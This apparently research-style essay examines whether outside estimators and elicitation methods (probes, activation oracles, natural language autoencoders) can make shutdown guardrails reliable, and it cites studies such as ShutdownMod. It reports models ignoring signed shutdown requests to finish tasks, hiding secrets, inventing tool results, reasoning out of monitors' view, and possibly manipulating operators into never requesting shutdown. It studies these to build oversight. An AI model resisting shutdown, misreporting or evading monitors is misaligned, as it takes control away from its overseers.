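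Their definition of honesty needs a change before a guardrail can use it. If the agent thinks an update has a 30 percent chance of disabling the relay, "yes, the order would still work" counts as honest because that outcome is more likely. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 needs the 30 percent figure. Bengio, in his 2025 talk on ELK, suggests asking about the probability itself, for example whether the probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer under the posterior, even when the outcome is uncertain.

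### Does a Bayesian guardrail avoid the problem?

A Bayesian guardrail needs a probability of harm under each of its theories. Bengio's 2024 essay on a cautious "scientist" AI led to a dispute in the forum thread *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* over where those probabilities would come from. The critics included Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who had worked together on detecting tampered measurements.

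Greenblatt argued that nearly all the interesting work is in finding out whether a theory implies harm. A theory might predict every reading on the status page without containing a quantity labelled "the relay is broken". Someone would have to extract that information from the theory, and in the hard cases people couldn't recognise the harm themselves or measure it soon afterwards. He considered this a very general version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because a guardrail has to cover harms that take years to appear, while the vault in ELK's example only has to keep a diamond safe for a short time.

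Greenblatt read Bengio's plan as an attempt to make the theories readable, which is roughly imitative generalization. He wanted to see readable theories that helped people predict text much better while still understanding what was going on. He worried that researchers would instead work on the probability calculations, which he thought were a smaller part of the problem.

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2024 paper on Bayesian guardrails, agrees that getting the harm estimates probably requires progress on ELK. But he suggested in the thread that a guardrail might learn many plausible models of harm and block an action if any of them classified it as harmful. The set would have to include the correct model, but the guardrail wouldn't have to identify it.

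The critics replied that the set would also contain models that classify almost every action as harmful. Under one such model, there is harm whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on, and the critics doubted that its probability would be very low. A guardrail that gave this model significant weight would block every action that used the agent's superior knowledge. Another commenter added that a guardrail that applied every possible definition of harm would be safe but completely useless.

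A small example shows when MacDermott's idea could work. Suppose the guardrail considers three readings of "the update breaks the relay":

| Reading | Posterior |
|---|---|
| **Apparent:** the status page shows a failure | 0.60 |
| **Real:** the relay stops delivering stop orders | 0.30 |
| **Confusing:** the status page shows a failure, or engineers can't follow the update | 0.10 |

The shortlist rule keeps the real reading if α is at most 1/3 and the confusing reading if α is at most 0.10. An α of 0.20 therefore keeps only the real reading, so the guardrail blocks the update that freezes the status page and allows harmless updates that engineers can't follow. But if the two readings swap posteriors, no value of α works, because any α low enough to keep the real reading also keeps the confusing one.

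More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all three readings fit simple updates and accurate status pages equally well. The Bayesian guardrail therefore needs a prior that favours the real reading over the confusing one, much as ordinary training needs something that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. MacDermott's suggestion makes this requirement easier to meet, since the real reading doesn't have to rank first.

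The thread also discussed whether exact Bayesian methods would improve on an ordinary ensemble. Greenblatt's side argued that an ensemble of N models already amounts to N samples from the posterior. It can't estimate probabilities much below 1/N, so a full posterior would help only if the guardrail had to consider very improbable models of harm. They expected such a guardrail to block everything because of models like the confusing reading. MacDermott thought it would still be a big advantage to choose how improbable a model must be before the guardrail ignores it, and to change that limit with the situation.

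Critics also asked how training could distinguish a model that is correctly confident that an unfamiliar action is safe from one that is mistakenly confident, when people can't tell which one is right. Calculating the posterior more accurately doesn't supply that information.

### LawZero's reply

According to Rob Wiblin's summary of his April 2026 interview with Bengio, Bengio intends LawZero's Predictor to address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Current language models may represent the truth internally but answer as some character would. Overseers could instead ask the Predictor about the facts directly.

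Bengio and colleagues give a fuller reply in the 2026 paper on the Predictor. A component called the Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language that bear on a question. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. For a risky update, the statements might be "the update writes to the relay's folder", with a probability of 0.90, and "if it does, the relay stops working", with a probability of 0.80. The update then has at least a 0.72 chance of breaking the relay. If the Predictor put that chance at 0.01, its answers would be inconsistent, and training would penalise the inconsistency.

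This gives auditors something to examine and makes a false answer harder to maintain, but consistent answers can still be false. If the Predictor also gave the first statement a probability of 0.01, the contradiction would disappear. Training would correct that error only if the data contained evidence about what the update writes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and they describe their solution to ELK as partial.

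They add that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution. A hidden aim inside the Predictor would either show up in its explanations or require the coordinated underestimates of harm that they argue are rare. The theorem doesn't refer to what the Predictor secretly believes, so the reply is correct but limited.

However, the theorem measures danger according to the posterior. If the posterior takes "the relay works" to mean "engineers would conclude that the relay works", a Predictor that matches it exactly counts as accurate, and the theorem does not protect against this mistake. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to favor the factual meaning, because a single fact about the relay can explain many different records. They have not proved this and call it a premise that experiments must support.

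Bengio's talk makes a different argument, based on how the Predictor behaves when it is unsure. He treats it as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He expects that, given enough data and computing power, the worst it would do is answer "unknown" when it knows the answer. People could still trust its confident answers, and a guardrail could block any action it didn't confidently call safe.

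The argument is convincing for mathematics, where people who check a proof carefully are rarely both confident and wrong. It is less convincing for the relay, because engineers who see a healthy status page would be confident but, if the page is frozen, wrong. A Predictor that had learned to report what engineers could verify would answer "true", not "unknown". Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems like LawZero's, and Ward co-wrote both papers.

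When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the Predictor's unobserved variables would drift. He suggested testing whether the meanings match what a normal language model would say. The test could detect a Predictor that uses "relay" to mean something else entirely. But a normal language model learned the word from people, so the test might not detect a Predictor that reports only what people would believe about the relay.

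### Whose knowledge has to come out?

LawZero's reply concerns what the Predictor might be hiding, but in the case of the old test machine, the acting agent has the missing knowledge. Suppose the Predictor is honest but has only the official network diagram. It reports its best estimate, a 1 percent chance that switching off the machine will block the stop order. A complete solution to ELK for the Predictor wouldn't change that figure, and the guardrail would still approve the action.

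The overseers would have to attach a reporter to the acting agent instead. Christiano and colleagues say the problem can be stated in almost the same way for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A solution would also take little extra compute, because they require the model to run at nearly its original speed with the reporter attached. The overseers would benefit from the agent's hour of work on the photo library without repeating it.

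But a reporter of this kind needs access to the agent's internal calculations, so it can't be used when another company runs the agent and shares only its outputs. An agent that plans may also be harder to question than a predictor. Christiano and colleagues are pessimistic about eliciting knowledge from models that have learned to search for plans, at least without more research. Such a model could work out which questions might appear in training and answer differently when it recognised a case that could not have come from training.

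Sometimes the agent has no knowledge to report. The agent rewarded only for reducing downtime chooses updates that stop the website from freezing, but it may never work out that they do this by disabling the relay, because the relay's condition doesn't affect its reward. If asked whether the stop order would still work, even an honest agent might answer that it doesn't know. A guardrail that blocks the update after this answer would protect the relay, but someone would have to test the relay before the agent could continue.

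## How well do elicitation and outside estimates work on current models?

Researchers can only score an elicitation method on questions they can already answer, so most train a model to know a fact and withhold it, then count how often the method recovers the fact. Some methods do well when the model is using the hidden fact at the time. They have been far less helpful for predicting the effects of a change, which an estimator of shutdown influence needs to do.

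### Probes for the truth

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test. The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" was. With "Bob" in an arithmetic prompt, for instance, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt.

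The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. On average, a probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method closed 75 percent of this gap. The models' errors always came with Bob's name, but nothing would mark the server agent's false answers.

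Fabien Roger and colleagues (2023) designed a test closer to the frozen status page. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, Roger's team trained models on proxies for an outcome, such as measurements that can go wrong. They then checked whether probes and further training, using only examples in which the proxies were accurate, could predict the outcome itself. They didn't train the models to know the true answers, so a failure could also mean that a model never knew the answer.

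Later work shows how a probe meant to detect what a model knows can instead pick up what it will say. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) compares probes for whether a model knows that a maths problem is solvable with probes for whether it will say so. The models encoded the two separately, and what they would say was easier to read in every model. A probe on the server agent could likewise pick up what the agent is about to tell its overseers about the relay instead of what it knows.

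Sometimes a probe adds very little. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) looks at the scores that models give to "yes" and "no" before they answer. Without a probe, the difference between the two scores separated valid from invalid statements with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe raised the AUROC by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only by 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' errors came mostly from a misplaced cut-off for saying "yes". Moving it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent and the larger one's from 85 to 94 percent. Overseers could try using these scores on the relay question first, though an agent that had learned to conceal the answer might give misleading scores too.

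### Recovering a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word that the model hints at but never says, an encoded instruction that it follows, and the user's gender. A smaller model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one conversation, and whatever the elicitation method had extracted. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

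In the best methods, which didn't need the model's activations, the researchers wrote the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor found the instruction and the gender more than 90 percent of the time. The same methods did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word.

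Methods that read activations also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little for these methods to find. Overseers of the server agent might therefore learn more by reading its activations while it chooses an update than while it answers questions about the relay.

These results depend on how the researchers trained the secret-keeping models. In an earlier draft, methods that read activations looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word, because narrow training had left traces of it throughout the model. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data to remove this advantage.

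In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried a more general method on the same secrets. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It recovered the encoded instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. For the secret word, the rates were 21 and 4 percent.

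The oracle was weaker on facts stored in a model's weights. The researchers taught models the tastes and backgrounds of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name. The oracle recovered about 14 percent of the facts from the activations of openly available models and 35 percent from those of Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly. The server agent's experience of millions of other servers is also stored in its weights, so it may be similarly hard to read.

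Activation oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 needs a probability, so someone would first have to measure how often the oracle is right about relays.

It might seem sensible to train an oracle on the particular agent it will read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They worked with models that gave hints about a hidden word, and compared oracles by how often they named the word exactly:

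| The oracle's training data came from | Hidden word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so these oracles had the information but didn't report it, possibly because the word was present throughout their training and never helped them tell one answer from another. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, which were harder for every oracle. For the server agent, the risk is that an oracle learns to ignore information that is always present in the agent.

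### Turning activations into descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without human labels, so it has none to imitate, unlike the reporters that might become human simulators. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards them for an accurate copy. But this rewards descriptions that help with the copying, whether or not they are true.

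*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen tried to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which someone wrote a book, and an essay writer's native language, first from the text and then from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, so the NLA had brought out knowledge that Qwen couldn't report directly.

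However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the text. If the estimator can read the evidence, a more capable estimator may help more than a tool for reading the agent. But no estimator could learn from the official network diagram that stop orders pass through the old test machine.

Another of their tests resembles the case of a server agent that reports checking a relay it never checked. Qwen had to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. They searched the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen was treating the result as invented, such as the phrase "mock license records". Honest transcripts produced false alarms only about 1 percent of the time. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions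 of the NLA.

Training an NLA for longer doesn't reliably make it a better auditing tool. All the scores rose in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the NLA became worse at revealing a book's period and the steps behind a maths answer, even though its copies of the activations kept improving. NLA descriptions also contain many false claims. Penalising these claims in a short final phase of training made the descriptions more accurate, but penalising them throughout mostly made the descriptions vague.

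An accurate copy of an activation is weak evidence that its description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the copying worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations more accurately.

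Comparing two models can make a secret easier to find. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described how a secret-keeping model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the hidden word for most of the models. To make the same comparison in the case of the old test machine, overseers would need a copy of the server agent that had never worked on the network fault.

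### Predicting the effect of a change

An August 2026 experiment comes closest in form to an outside estimate of shutdown influence, although it doesn't involve shutdown. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an outside model to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables in the code.

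The predictor saw the original conversation and a description of the edit, and estimated the chance that

|P(behaviour | edited prompt) − P(behaviour | original prompt)| ≥ 0.30.

This has the same structure as shutdown influence, with the original prompt as the default action. The researchers found the true answers by running both prompts 30 times. They kept only edits that changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15.

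With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the AUROC over 1,294 predictions about Gemma was 0.814 from the conversation alone. Three tools for reading Gemma's activations failed to improve it:

| What Opus 4.8 could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features | 0.812 |

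The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA, with its score falling from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The NLA's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered.

When the NLA changed Opus 4.8's prediction, the shift was usually towards no effect. Accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent for edits that did nothing, but fell from 73 to 63 percent for edits that had an effect. An estimator with the same bias would be dangerous as a guardrail because, although it would block fewer harmless updates, it would approve more that break the relay.

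The tools might be more useful when the estimator lacks information that the model being studied has. Opus 4.8 could already read everything in Gemma's conversation, so much of what the tools reported was redundant. An estimator with no information about the old test machine has more to gain from the server agent's activations.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has special insight into its own behaviour by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did when both had the same training data. An outside estimator may therefore be able to predict an agent's behaviour about as well as the agent can, though the agent may still know more about the server.

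### How much visible reasoning reveals

Many models write their reasoning before they answer, and overseers could check it for signs that an update will affect the relay. But Karvonen and colleagues found many cases in which the written reasoning didn't make the cause of a model's behaviour easy to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

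### What shutdown tests measure

An estimator also needs to know whether the agent will obey a stop order that reaches it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. The model under test reads the recording up to that point and then the request. It can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from its trusted operator.

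The requests covered six scenarios:

- a direct instruction to stop
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a production failure that needs the agent's resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95 percent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process

Seven models faced every scenario at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). Some models carried on even after confirming the signature, often to finish the task.

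The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
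| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An estimator could use such figures. Suppose the server agent behaves like Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2, a stop order is certain to arrive, and only the agent's compliance can stop it. If every reply except a failure to comply counts as a stop, the probability of shutdown is 0.883 with the signature check and 0.525 without it. An update that removed the check would have an influence of −0.358. But one compliance rate for each model isn't enough. With the check, Qwen failed to comply 11.7 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 0.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so the estimator would need tests that resemble the agent's actual work.

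Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, and gave average scores of 0.948 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2. They gave SWE-chat 0.788, close to the 0.807 they gave separate transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat tests therefore look fairly realistic to outside judges, though these scores don't measure what the tested models suspected.

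*ShutdownMod* tests only obedience. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The tests also don't show whether a real process would stay off, because the researchers recorded only the model's reply. In the server example, the tests don't measure whether an update breaks the relay or makes the overseers less likely to send the order.

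### The missing experiment

None of these studies uses an outside model to estimate shutdown influence for an agent that knows more than the model does. The secret-keeping tests include a better-informed model but no proposed action. In the prompt-editing study, an outside predictor forecasts cause and effect, but it can read the whole conversation. *ShutdownMod* includes shutdown requests but no estimator.

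An experiment could combine the three on 200 isolated copies of a server, each with a hidden weakness in its relay, such as a route through an old machine or a conflict over network ports. An agent would explore each server, draft 50 updates and propose one. The estimator would see only the proposed update and the official documentation.

To find the true answer, the researchers would install each proposed update on one copy, leave another copy unchanged, and send stop orders to both. About 270 orders to each copy would usually be enough to detect a fall in reliability from 0.98 to 0.93. They would also test a randomly chosen draft from each server to measure how much of the harm comes from the agent's choice of draft. If 1 percent of drafts disable the relay and the agent proposes such a draft whenever it can, it would make about 80 harmful proposals across the 200 servers.

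The estimator would then judge every proposal four times, with different information:

1. the update and the documentation alone
2. the agent's written explanation as well
3. a reading of the agent's activations instead of the explanation
4. everything the agent observed

Suppose it approves 76 of the 80 harmful updates with the documentation alone, 40 with the activations, and 4 with all the agent's observations. Reading the activations has then closed half the gap:

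(76 − 40) / (76 − 4) = 0.5.

The researchers would also have to count the harmless updates that the estimator blocks in each condition, because an estimator that blocked every update would catch all the harmful ones.

Researchers testing an elicitation method should include two kinds of agent. The first would have learned how stop orders reach the relay, which the researchers could confirm by asking it to repair a broken route. The second would have learned only which updates reduce downtime, so there would be no knowledge of the relay to elicit. If the estimator had access to the activations and still approved as many harmful updates from the first agent as from the second, the elicitation method would have failed.

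This design tests only whether a stop order works. To test whether overseers would send one, the researchers could stage a serious fault for two groups of operators, one that had read the agent's reports and one that had read the raw logs. The estimator would forecast the difference between the groups in how many operators sent the order.
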